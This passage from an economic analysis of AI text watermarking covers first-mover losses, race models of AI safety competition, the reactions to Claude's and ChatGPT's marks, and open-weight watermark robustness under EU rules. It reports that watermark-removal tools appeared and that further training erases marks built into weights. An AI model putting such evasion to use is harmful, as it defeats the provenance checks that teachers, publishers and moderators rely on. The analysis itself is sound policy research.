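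A small change in one developer's requirements can also stop the sequence. Suppose the first of four developers would mark alone, the second once one rival marks, the third once two do, and the fourth once three do. All four end up marking. If the second developer instead waits for two rivals, only the first marks, although all four would be content to mark if the second and third moved on the same day. Ozment and Schechter list such joint moves among six ways to start adoption. The others are to compel everyone, compel some users, subsidise adoption, bundle the technology with something people already want, or design it to be useful inside a single organisation.

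Their case studies fit the model. SSH, a secure way to log in to other computers, spread easily because an organisation got almost the full benefit as soon as its own staff switched, and the new commands worked much like the old ones. HTTPS, which secures connections to websites, spread among merchants after Visa and Mastercard required it, but by 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates, compared with 40 million .com domain names. IPsec, which can secure any internet traffic, remained mostly a tool for companies' private networks. A developer can also use its own mark privately, for example to catch copying, but the history of IPsec suggests that such use may not lead to wider adoption.

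Ozment and Schechter also describe a problem with technologies that prove where a message came from. If some honest people never sign their email, a recipient cannot tell an honest unsigned message from a forgery. Accepting unsigned messages loses the benefit of signatures, and rejecting them cuts the recipient off from everyone who has not adopted them. AI marks have the same problem in reverse, because as long as some developers do not mark their output, nobody can tell it from human writing by checking for a mark.

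A domain can use DNSSEC, a secured version of the internet's directory of names, to publish a statement that it always signs its email. Recipients can then safely reject unsigned mail that claims to come from that domain. This does not work for AI text, because an unmarked essay does not claim to come from ChatGPT, so a list of developers who mark their output would not help a teacher reading it.

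In *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, Trammell (2018) notes that optional security protocols have been hard to deploy. He attributes this to uncertain incentives and the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a warning without considering how common its innocent causes are. When most missing signatures have innocent causes, a missing signature is weak evidence of an attack.

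### Releasing early and the fear of missing out

The recent models below deal with AI safety in general rather than marking, but they show how competition can push companies towards a choice that all of them regret.

*AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), studies when two firms release an AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release at once or spend one period testing. An unsafe release costs the firm money and leads it to withdraw the product. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market after its rival arrives, because it has gathered user data and its users find switching troublesome.

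Their formulas give the payoffs below for one simple case. Each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, an unsafe release costs as much as a safe one earns in a period, testing is perfect, and the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. Earnings are in units of one period's profit for a firm with a safe product and no competitor.

| Share the first firm keeps | Both release early | Both wait | Release early, rival waits | Wait, rival releases early | Stable outcome |
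|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.180 | Both wait |
| 70% | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.215 | 0.135 | Both wait, or both release early |
| 80% | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.260 | 0.090 | Both release early |

In every row, both firms would be better off if they both waited. At 80% the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 70% each firm waits if it expects the other to wait, and releases early if it fears that the other will. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out", and find that it greatly widens the conditions under which firms race. Firms are also more likely to race when their systems share more of the same flaws, because it is then more likely that both systems are safe and the firms compete later.

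The risk of marking alone depends partly on whether customers who leave over the mark come back. If they can return easily, the developer risks little. If a rival's assistant has adapted to their habits and is built into their other software, the developer could lose them permanently after one year of marking alone.

When testing is poor, firms in the model may instead delay, because a rival's release will show them whether their own system is safe. Whether they race or wait depends on how much advantage the first firm keeps and how much the second can learn. Choi and colleagues do not model spending on safety, so their paper is relevant to when firms decide to mark, but not to how good the mark will be.

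### Whether fear of a shared disaster holds developers together

*Racing to the Precipice*, a much-cited 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build a powerful AI system. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be, and care slows it down. The fastest team wins, and the less careful it was, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster. The danger grows with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. It also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to be less careful.

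*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces a later game by Domingos and Han, in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A company that develops safely earns 1.0 if its rival does the same and 0.6 if not. A company that develops unsafely earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one. It therefore earns 1.4 more per round than it would by developing safely, whatever its rival does, and it advances 1.5 steps instead of 1. The only drawback is a risk to the company itself, which builds up over time.

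A developer that skips safety work may be harmed by the resulting accident, but the harm from unmarked text falls mostly on teachers, readers and moderators. The game therefore includes a reason for caution that mostly does not apply when a developer decides whether to mark its output.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms will slow down together without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits. The firms can see each other's progress and respond to it, whereas teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model decide only once.

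The result depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how risky it is to race. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and s the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed.

- If the hazard is below (1 − s)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace together, and racing is stable.
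- If it is between that value and (1 − s)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable.
- If it is above (1 − s)α, keeping to a safe pace is stable and racing is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and s is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1.0. The middle range has the same structure as the marking example with the 80% threshold. The low range looks most relevant to marking, because it is hard to imagine unmarked text causing a disaster that ends every developer's profits. Fear of a shared loss is a better reason to expect cooperation on dangerous capabilities than on marking.

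Fudenberg and Koh also show that slow detection makes cooperation harder. For the same values with a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, a firm that keeps to the safe pace with its rival earns 0.400 times its current rate of profit. If it races, it earns 0.345 if the rival notices at once and 0.417 if the rival never notices. So the firms stay together only if each can spot a breach soon enough. A developer that quietly weakens its mark is in a similar position to the racing firm.

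Transparency increases the danger in one of these models and reduces it in the other, but the results are compatible. A team in a one-time race is tempted to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, whereas a firm that knows a rival has broken an agreement can respond. For output marking, the useful information is whether rivals still mark their output.

### What makes joint marking more likely

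*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, names five things that make a company more likely to cooperate on AI safety. The paper has no formal model, but each of the five matches one number in the example with a shared gain. Trust matches the probability p. The table shows how far the required 80% falls if each of the other four improves by 4.

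| What changes | Change in the example | Confidence a developer then needs |
|---|---|---|
| More to gain if both cooperate | 112 becomes 116 | 57% |
| Less to gain by exploiting a rival that cooperates | 110 becomes 106 | 57% |
| Less to lose by cooperating alone | 92 becomes 96 | 67% |
| More to lose if nobody cooperates | 100 becomes 96 | 67% |

In this example, reducing what a developer can gain by staying out helps more than protecting one that marks alone. Anything that stops customers moving from a marker to a rival does both, because each move lowers the marker's earnings and raises the rival's. If 6 in margin moved instead of 10, a lone marker would earn 96, the rival would earn 106, and the required confidence would fall to 40%.

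Voluntary pledges can also change the payoffs if companies are penalised for breaking them. The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts, Francisco Santos and Luís Moniz Pereira modelled this in a 2022 paper, *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development*. In their model, companies may sign a binding agreement to act safely, and their peers or an institution sanction those that sign and then break it. Han and colleagues found that such agreements led to good results for society in all the short races they considered, while sanctioning every risky company could stifle useful innovation.

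In the first example, the developers could sign a pledge to mark that takes effect only if both sign, with a penalty of 9 for breaking it. A developer that signs and cheats would earn 110 − 9 = 101, less than the 102 it earns by keeping its word. Signing is safe because the pledge lapses if the rival refuses. Both developers would therefore sign and mark, whereas neither would mark without the pledge. If there were no penalty, cheating would earn 110 again, so the pledge would leave the prisoner's dilemma unchanged, apart from any damage to the company's reputation.

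### When customers reward the first mover

All of this assumes that marking drives customers away. Some customers may prefer a marked product, and competition would then push developers towards marking. Suppose a lone marker loses wary customers worth 3 but wins others worth 5 from its rival. It earns 104, and the rival falls to 98. The rival can earn 102 by marking too, so both soon mark. The first mover keeps its lead only until then, which need not take long when code such as SynthID-Text is free to use.

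Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives the most developed version of this argument. In its model, one AI company supplies a language model to several firms that compete to sell to the public, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the travel agency's reputation suffers or it faces a penalty. Both the AI company and the firms can spend money to make such accidents rarer. The model covers only everyday failures, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and not catastrophic risks.

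In this model, competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. Safety work lowers a firm's costs, which lets it take business from the others. Suppose two firms sell similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and each has costs of 0.50 per unit. If one cuts its costs to 0.45 through better safety, its profit before the cost of the safety work rises by 36% and its rival's falls by 13%. If both do so, each firm's profit rises by only 21%. Each firm therefore has a stronger reason to invest than the two would have if they decided together, which is the reverse of the prisoner's dilemma.

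The argument works only if the buyer suffers when safety is poor, as a travel agency does when its chatbot is bad. A business with its own marking duties under EU law also suffers if its supplier does not mark, because it has to find another way to meet them. But a student, or a company that sells generated reviews, is better off if nobody can identify the text. Buyers must also be able to tell a good mark from a weak one, which is difficult while developers restrict access to their detectors. And the customers who want marks must be worth more than those who leave, unless the developer makes marking optional and serves both groups, as OpenAI does for business customers outside Europe.

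Tsoy finds that the AI company itself may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry, because its safety work benefits every firm that uses its model but the fees it negotiates return only part of that value. This matters for marks because, as Susser and colleagues point out, current watermarking methods need the model provider's cooperation. A travel agency can train its chatbot to stop giving legal advice, but it cannot watermark text from a model that somebody else runs. The businesses with the strongest commercial reason to want marks must therefore persuade a supplier whose own reason is weaker, and a small customer has little leverage.

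## Estimating how many customers the first mover loses

So far L, the share of customers a developer loses by marking alone, has been an invented number. Three developers have now produced some evidence. OpenAI built a text watermark, asked its users about it and held it back. Google marked text from Gemini from 2024, when no large rival did. Anthropic started marking Claude's text worldwide in August 2026, with no way to switch the mark off. None of the three has published its first-mover penalty, the business a developer loses by adopting a feature like this before its rivals, so outsiders have to estimate it from surveys, complaints and spending data.

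### The survey behind OpenAI's decision to wait

In early August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT's text but had not released it. According to The Decoder (2024), OpenAI's staff had discussed the project for about two years, the tool had been ready for about a year, and releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button".

The newspaper had also seen internal documents about two surveys from April 2023, and Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, quotes its account of them. One survey, which OpenAI commissioned, found that people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users, 69% believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% expected to use ChatGPT less if OpenAI marked its text "and a rival didn't".

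Some retellings dropped the condition that rivals don't mark their output. The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT* reports that nearly 30% of users would cut back if the system were in place, without mentioning rivals. The condition matters because it makes the answer an estimate of L for a developer that marks alone.

The press reports only paraphrase the question, and they omit how many users OpenAI asked, in which countries, and how large a drop in use "less" meant. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and the public debate over it was mostly about cheating at school, so its users then may have answered differently than the businesses and programmers who pay for these products now would.

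The two surveys can be reconciled, because the same person can want a tool that checks other people's text and still avoid a product that marks their own.

OpenAI told TechCrunch that its method was technically promising but carried risks it was still weighing, including how easily bad actors could get round it and a possible disproportionate effect on groups such as non-English speakers. Those are real problems. OpenAI's public reasons for waiting did not mention customers, but it also asked its users what they would do if it marked its output and a rival did not, so it was plainly thinking about its market as well. Willison concluded at the time that because a determined cheat can move to another model, marking is ineffective and also puts the developer that does it at a disadvantage.

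Days after the story broke, YouGov (2024) asked 12,911 US adults whether a tool that could detect AI-written text would make them more or less likely to write with AI. The four answers drew 15%, 19%, 50% and 16%. If they follow the order of the question, with "no difference" and "not sure" at the end, 15% would be more likely to write with AI and 19% less likely. The poll cannot confirm or refute OpenAI's 30%, because it included people who never use AI and did not mention a rival without a mark. It does suggest that some people would welcome detection, which OpenAI's question, as the press reported it, could not show.

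### Turning a survey answer into L

A survey gives the share of users who object. To get from there to L, a forecaster needs two more numbers, the share of objectors who act on what they said and the part of their custom that each takes away:

L = share who object × share of those who act × part of their custom they withdraw

If 30% of customers object, all of them act on it, and each cuts use by a quarter, the first mover loses 7.5% of total use. The table keeps the 30% fixed and varies the share who act and the size of the cut.

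| Objectors who act | Each cuts use by a tenth | Each cuts use by a quarter | Each leaves altogether |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3% | 7.5% | 30% |
| One in three | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| One in ten | 0.3% | 0.75% | 3% |
| One in fifteen | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |

In the earlier example, a developer with a $1 billion margin gained from marking only if L, the share of customers lost, was below 0.5% with no threat of a sanction, or below 2.5% with an expected fine of $20 million. If the 30% survey figure for objectors is cut to a quarter, or 7.5% of customers, the developer breaks even when one in fifteen of those objectors leaves in the first case, and one in three in the second. The same 30% can therefore support either decision, depending mostly on how many objectors leave, which a survey of intentions cannot measure.

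A drop in use may not reduce margin by the same proportion. Somebody who pays a flat monthly subscription and uses the product a quarter less still pays the same and costs less to serve. The developer loses money only when that person cancels or moves to a cheaper plan. A business that pays by the token and cuts its use by a quarter immediately pays a quarter less. Objectors may also bring in more or less margin than the average customer. If the 30% were mostly students on free accounts who brought in a tenth of the margin, a quarter cut would reduce total margin by 2.5%, not 7.5%.

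OpenAI's decision to hold back the mark gives only limited evidence about L. It showed that OpenAI thought L was above its own break-even point, but that point could be well under 1%, so OpenAI could have made the same decision while believing L was far below 7.5%.

### Google's two years of marking alone

Google was the only company with a text watermark in production before the EU rules took effect, according to the personal newsletter of mvidmar. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that Google marks most of its AI-generated text. Google was therefore in the situation the 2023 survey asked about, marking its text while its rivals did not. The rollout met little protest, although the survey results, taken literally, pointed to trouble.

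Awareness probably explains the difference. Survey respondents are all told about the watermark before they are asked for a reaction, whereas most Gemini users have probably never heard of it. Google's experiment on 20 million responses could detect damage to quality but not anger at discovering the watermark, because the people rating the answers did not know which ones carried it.

The formula therefore needs a fourth factor for the share of customers who learn of the mark. If one in twenty does, the estimated loss from a literal reading of OpenAI's survey drops from 7.5% to under 0.4%.

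Even a Gemini user who knew about the watermark had little reason to leave, since a teacher or a client could not check for it. Many people also use Gemini inside Google products that they would not give up over a watermark. Google's experience is good evidence that L is small when a mark is obscure and hard to check, but weak evidence about a mark that makes the news.

### The reaction to Claude's watermark

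Anthropic's change made the news, although the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that the company disclosed it in a help-centre update rather than a product announcement.

Anthropic said on 14 August that it could not yet reliably limit the mark to Europe, but it did not explain why. One likely difficulty is that other companies build products on Claude, so text it writes for an American firm may reach a European reader. We can therefore infer from Anthropic's choice only that it expected to lose less by marking everywhere than by rushing a regional limit or getting one wrong.

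*Business Insider* reported on 14 August that dozens of people had said on X that week that they had cancelled Claude over the watermark. It interviewed four of them, some of whom showed confirmation of their cancellations. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026) retells the interviews in some detail. One of the four, who works in public policy, had been paying for Claude Max, which starts at $100 a month, and was switching to other tools, including Grok. This customer feared that the mark would remain in original writing that Claude had only translated, spell-checked or tidied, which could cause trouble in workplaces and universities with strict rules on AI. Others did not want a permanent sign of AI use in work for clients, such as programming projects.

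According to Gizmodo, some of those who complained admitted that they did not want clients or teachers who expected human work to find out they had used AI. A developer can try to win back customers who have other complaints with an explanation, as Anthropic did about light proofreading. It has no answer for customers who want to hide their AI use, because the mark is meant to reveal it. Any product of similar quality without a mark will suit them better.

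Other users looked for a way to keep using Claude without the watermark. *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several removal tools that appeared within days. One collected more than 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, though starring takes one click and indicates interest rather than use. Its maker claims to support attribution but objects that the watermark doesn't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it helped edit. US searches for such tools rose 60% in a week.

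Tools that remove the mark lower L, the number of customers the first mover loses. A customer who can remove the mark has less reason to cancel, so the developer keeps the revenue, but the schools and publishers the mark was meant to help lose its benefit. If Anthropic's sales have held steady, removal tools may be part of the reason.

Anthropic told *Business Insider* that it had seen no rise in cancellations since it announced the watermark. Outsiders can't work out what share of customers left from posts about cancelling alone. If 60 people posted and each represented 100 others who left without saying so, about 6,000 customers left, which is 0.6% of a million subscribers but only 0.06% of ten million.

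The statement about cancellations is more useful. If 5% of subscribers cancel in an ordinary month, about 0.83% cancel in any five days. If that figure normally varies by a tenth, an extra 0.08% of subscribers could leave in the first five days without anybody noticing. Losing an extra 1% of subscribers would more than double cancellations, and the company would almost certainly notice. If the statement is true, an immediate loss of 1% or more of subscribers is very unlikely.

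This also gives a rough comparison of what users said they would do and what they did. If 30% of Claude's subscribers disliked the mark as much as ChatGPT's users said they would in 2023, and no more than 0.08% cancelled immediately, then at most about one objector in 360 cancelled immediately. Some of the others will have used Claude less, left later, or never heard about the mark.

However, the statement covers less than a week, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it. It leaves out people who decided not to subscribe and people who kept their subscription but moved some of their work elsewhere. The largest gap is business customers, of which Anthropic had 300,000 in September 2025. Companies with contracts tend to reconsider at renewal, not in the week of a news story. A 1% loss would be 3,000 companies, and it might take a year to show.

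### Separating the watermark from other complaints

Claude's customers had other reasons to leave in 2026. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users were cancelling because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. An AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In May, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), Anthropic put subscribers' use of outside agent tools on a separate credit meter, and OpenAI used the change to attract them to Codex. Gizmodo reported that in August some people who announced that they had cancelled also cited an unrelated newspaper article about the family of Anthropic's chief executive. Gizmodo suggested that the cancellations might be a blip or even less, since people regularly complain about AI companies on X and say they are leaving.

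Some of the dozens of people who blamed the watermark were probably about to leave anyway and cited it because it was a convenient reason that week. That would explain why total cancellations stayed flat.

Customers who would soon have left anyway should count for less in L. Suppose 1,000 customers cancel and give the watermark as their reason, but 400 of them would have left within three months regardless, after a month and a half on average. Over a year, the developer loses 600 customers for twelve months and 400 for one and a half because of the mark, or 7,800 customer-months. Attributing all 1,000 departures to the mark for the full year gives 12,000, which overstates the loss by more than half.

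The reasons customers give for cancelling can also undercount the losses caused by a watermark. Somebody who put up with the usage limits in May and then heard about the watermark may cancel in October and mention only the limits. A developer can avoid both errors by ignoring the reasons people give and comparing total cancellations with the number it would have expected without the mark. Only Anthropic has the figures to do this for Claude.

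### OpenAI's regional rollout

OpenAI could watch all this before it acted. In August it told ChatGPT users that it planned to extend its marks to all kinds of output, including text, but did not say how or when, according to Information Age. On 5 October it gave details of the default, which applies only in the EU. The default covers eligible users on every ChatGPT and Codex plan, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Customers anywhere who use OpenAI's programming interface (API) can switch the mark on for selected models, but Rijo reports that it is off by default. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector. Abu-Fadel notes that OpenAI has not said whether the mark will ever become a worldwide default.

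OpenAI said it was taking a phased approach because the technology was early and significantly limited, and added that views on the responsible uses of text marks were still developing. It said much the same in 2024. The plan is also what one would expect if OpenAI believed its 2023 survey. In the EU, the law also binds ChatGPT's main rivals, so users who dislike marks have few alternatives. Elsewhere, users could switch to a rival, and OpenAI marks text only for business customers who ask for it.

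Suppose a hypothetical developer earns 15% of its margin in the EU, and that marking would lose it 1% of its customers there, where rivals must also mark, and 5% elsewhere. Marking only in the EU would then cost 0.15% of its total margin, compared with 4.4% for marking everywhere. If it expected to lose only 0.2% of customers outside the EU, it would have much less reason to build separate systems for the EU and other markets.

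Anthropic and OpenAI may have acted on different estimates of L, or they may have had the same estimate but faced different engineering problems. OpenAI's regional launch shows that one large developer found a workable way to mark output by region within about two months of the law taking effect, although it marked output by default only in two of its own products.

Neither company had changed course by early December. Anthropic still applied the mark wherever it offered Claude and had not made it optional for business customers outside Europe, as OpenAI had from the start. Anthropic had also carried out its August plan to extend the mark to older models, as far back as Claude Opus 3, but this is weak evidence about customers because the law required it in the EU. Still, by December Anthropic had four months of sales figures, and if it had been losing many customers over the mark, it would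 have had good reason to copy OpenAI's opt-in.

### Looking for the loss in market data

Outsiders have very little data for this estimate. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, explains that neither company is publicly traded or discloses its finances, so analysts rely on spending data from third parties. The best known come from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software to American businesses.

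Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that Anthropic had taken the lead among Ramp's customers in May, with 41% against OpenAI's 39%, and that OpenAI had since been catching up, though Anthropic was still ahead in August. The article appeared on 22 August, less than two weeks after the watermark became news, so most of the movement since May must have come earlier, in the months after the complaints about code quality and usage limits.

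The same article reports that businesses switch easily between models as performance, price and data limits change. If only one developer marks its output, customers who dislike the mark can leave quickly, but they can return just as easily if the developer drops it.

Anthropic's growth does not establish the size of L either. Ramp (2026) ranks it as the fastest-growing software company on its platform, with adoption up 142% on the year, though most of that year came before the mark. L is a loss compared with what would have happened without the mark, so a company can lose customers in this sense while growing fast. If adoption would otherwise have risen by 145%, the developer has 2.42 times as many customers as a year earlier instead of 2.45 times. That is a loss of 1.2%, which is not visible in the headline figure.

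*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Ramp customers' spending on AI rose 1.65% from September to October, the latest month in Ramp's figures, reaching a new peak. American businesses were evidently not giving up AI over watermarks, which is roughly the reaction YouGov had asked about. But total spending doesn't show whether some of them switched from a marked product to an unmarked one.

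OpenAI's regional rollout allows a better test, if anybody can get the data. Since the autumn, ChatGPT and Claude have both marked text for subscribers in the EU, while in the United States only Claude has. Customers who leave over marks should leave Claude for ChatGPT in the United States but not in the EU. Suppose Claude had 20% of chatbot subscriptions in both places in July 2026, before either product marked text, and that by the following March it still had 20% in the EU but only 19.6% in the United States. That 0.4-point gap is 2% of Claude's customers, which would be an estimate of L for a developer whose main rival does not mark text.

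The estimate would be wrong if something else had changed in only one of the two places, such as a price or the launch date of a new model. It should also leave out API customers, because OpenAI keeps the mark off by default for them in the EU too. And it needs figures for European subscribers, while Ramp's data covers only American businesses. Anthropic could make the comparison, at least for its own sales, and so could a payments company with customers on both continents.

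A developer could measure L more directly by marking the text of a random half of its users outside the EU, telling those users about it, and counting who leaves. Google used random groups in its test but didn't tell users about the marking.

### A working range

A developer that marks all its text, gets some press attention and keeps its detector closed would probably lose less than 1% of its customers in the first year. This estimate is a judgement based mostly on Google's quiet two years and on Anthropic's statement about cancellations, which is thin evidence from an interested party. The loss could still reach 2% or 3% if business customers left slowly as their contracts ended. A literal reading of OpenAI's survey gives a loss of 7.5%, which is hard to reconcile with what has happened since, although nobody can rule it out for particular groups, such as students or people who sell writing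 as their own.

Whether that loss is small enough depends on the developer's other numbers. In the earlier example, a 0.8% loss would be too much without a sanction but easily bearable with one.

The estimate should rise if detectors become publicly available. So far, customers who stay with a marked product run little risk, because hardly anyone can check their text. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*, reported on 2 December that the public still had no effective detection tools. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2022 proposal started the family of methods that includes Claude's watermark, was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" by the lack of tools.

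Anthropic originally planned a free checking service for users and third parties, according to 凤凰网科技, but its text detector was still in private preview in December. If Anthropic or another developer lets every teacher and client check a text, more customers will hear about the mark and have more reason to fear it. ChatGPT's users had a similar situation in mind in 2023, when OpenAI asked them about detecting cheats. Their answers may therefore be a better forecast of what happens once detectors are public than of what happened in 2026.

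## Allowing for open-weight models and others who do not mark

A developer that marks its output competes with some products whose output may never be marked. A closed rival, which runs its models on its own servers, can start marking at any time. Open-weight models are harder to include, because the developer cannot add marking to copies of the weights (the numbers learned in training) that people have already downloaded.

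### Why the mark depends on whoever runs the model

A model's weights determine only how probable each possible next token is. A separate program, the inference engine, picks the token and adds watermarks such as SynthID-Text as it does so. Google controls both the weights and the engine for Gemini, but anyone who downloads a model chooses the engine and its settings, so the text has a watermark only if that person wants one. This is why, according to *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, the watermarks that work for closed models do not carry over to open ones.

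The same separation lets an operator watermark a model that somebody else trained. In September 2026, engineers from Mistral and the software company Red Hat described a watermark they had added to vLLM, an open-source inference engine. *Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026) reported tests on Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Scores with and without the mark on mathematics, programming and following instructions differed by one or two points, in no consistent direction and with overlapping error bars.

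But each operator has its own key. If fifty companies host the same open-weight model with the watermark on, a teacher needs access to fifty detectors, and some of the companies may not offer one.

### Marks built into the weights

Researchers have tried to train the mark into the model itself, so that it appears whichever program picks the tokens. The trained model's probabilities slightly favour a secret pattern. *OpenStamp* (2026), one such method, detects the mark by comparing how likely a passage is under the marked model and under the original.

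Suppose the original model gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% probability each, and the marked model gives "grey" 55%. Each "grey" adds ln(0.55/0.50), or 0.095, to the evidence for a mark, and each "overcast" subtracts 0.105. Text from the marked model gains 0.005 per choice on average, which adds up over a long passage. If somebody later trains the model on their own data and "grey" drifts back to 50%, the average falls to −0.005 and the detector no longer finds the mark.

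Building a mark into a model reduces quality only slightly, at least in small models. In *MarkTune* (2025), researchers trained models to produce a stronger signal while keeping them close to a high-quality reference, and came near the quality and detection rates of a watermark applied during generation. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that marked versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored within about two percentage points of the original on three standard tests.

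Making the mark last is harder, because people who download a model often compress it to fit cheaper hardware, merge it with another model or train it further for a particular job. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) tested the OpenStamp mark after several such changes. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a similar test of a different mark, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

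| Mark and model | Change to the model | Marked passages found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp, in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B | Compression, or deletion of 30% of the weights | 86% to 95% |
| OpenStamp, same models | 500 steps of further training | 29% and 12% |
| OpenMark, in Llama-3-8B | 300 steps of further training on mathematics | 43% |
| OpenMark, same model | 1,500 steps | 17% |
| Best earlier method in the OpenMark test | 300 steps, then 1,500 steps | 22%, then 8% |

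The marks survive compression well but hold up poorly under further training. Companies normally adapt open models this way, so they can weaken the marks without meaning to. OpenStamp also reports the effect of training marked models to follow instructions, a routine step in making a chatbot. Afterwards, the mark could stay strong in general text but weaken in the model's replies to instructions, which are most of what a chatbot writes.

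All these models are small. A model with a trillion parameters costs much more to retrain, so more people will probably use it as released, and its mark may last longer. These experiments did not test that.

Developers have a better commercial reason to add a narrower mark. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes a model that marks its replies only on one chosen subject or in one language, such as French. The owner can question a suspicious product in French to learn whether somebody has used the model in breach of its licence. The researchers found that this fingerprint survived all the common ways of deploying a model. It protects the developer's property but does almost nothing for a teacher or moderator trying to identify AI-written text, and an open-weight developer could reasonably adopt only this kind of mark.

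### How the Code of Practice treats open-weight models

Article 50 requires the provider of an AI system, such as a chat app, to mark its output. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) explains that a model alone is not a system, because it needs further components such as a user interface. A developer that only publishes weights therefore has no duty to mark. A company that builds an app on those weights does have this duty, and an open-source licence does not exempt it. Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice* warns that most such companies become providers without noticing.

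The EU's Code of Practice could have closed the gap by asking developers to mark the weights. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft suggested encoding marks in open-weight models during training, to make compliance easier for companies that build on them. The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), only "encourages" signatories that provide models to watermark at the model level and to offer a detector before release, and it defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary.

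It also requires signatories to forbid users to strip metadata marks, but for models under free and open-source licences they need only mention this as good practice in the documentation. Signatories must keep their signing keys secret, except where the setting makes that impossible, for example when the software runs on the user's own machine.

The softer wording is defensible because marks in weights fade so quickly that a strict rule would have been hard to meet. But it leaves the duty with the thousands of companies that build on open models rather than the few developers that release them. To make this manageable, the Code lets a company rely on marks, detectors and test results from its model supplier, although the company stays responsible for the result. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) points out that model developers may sign the Code even though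 Article 50 does not bind them. The law and the Code have little practical effect on a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

### What open-weight developers do

Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, signed the Code's section for providers. It began marking its outputs on 2 December 2026, the day the transition period for existing systems ended. KIberblick's *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (2026) lists the defaults.

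| How the customer uses the model | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe, Mistral's assistant | On, except for text from its command-line version | Nobody |
| Studio, its platform for businesses | Off | An administrator, for the whole organisation |
| API | Off | The customer's programmers, in each request |
| The customer's own hardware | Off | The customer, with its own keys and certificate |

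Mistral marks by default only in Vibe, the product where it is most clearly the provider with the legal duty to mark. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* explains that marking is off by default elsewhere because customers who build their own AI systems may prefer a different marking tool. That is a fair reason, but a customer outside the EU who doesn't think about marking will produce unmarked text. Anthropic's API, by contrast, marks output whether or not the customer wants it.

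Mistral also marks text from other developers' models that it hosts on Vibe, except for some transcription and text-recognition models. A company that hosts open-weight models can therefore mark some of the text that the models' developers leave unmarked. Customers who run Mistral's models themselves have to create and store their own keys, so Mistral's detector cannot recognise the text they generate.

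It is less clear what Moonshot (which makes Kimi), DeepSeek and Amazon do. China's labelling rules cover the services that Moonshot and DeepSeek run there, and Article 50 applies to all three companies wherever people use their assistants' output in the EU. These rules cover a developer's own services and contain little about downloaded copies. If an American hosting company runs a Kimi or DeepSeek model, the text it generates for customers will normally be marked only if the host has turned marking on. To judge a developer that releases open weights, an observer should check whether the weights themselves contain a mark and whether the software the developer recommends for running them marks output by default.

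Some developers of open image models have supplied such a default. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs used an open-source library to include invisible watermarks in some of their models. However, only 38% of the 50 image systems in the study marked their output adequately.

### What unmarked output does to the value of marks

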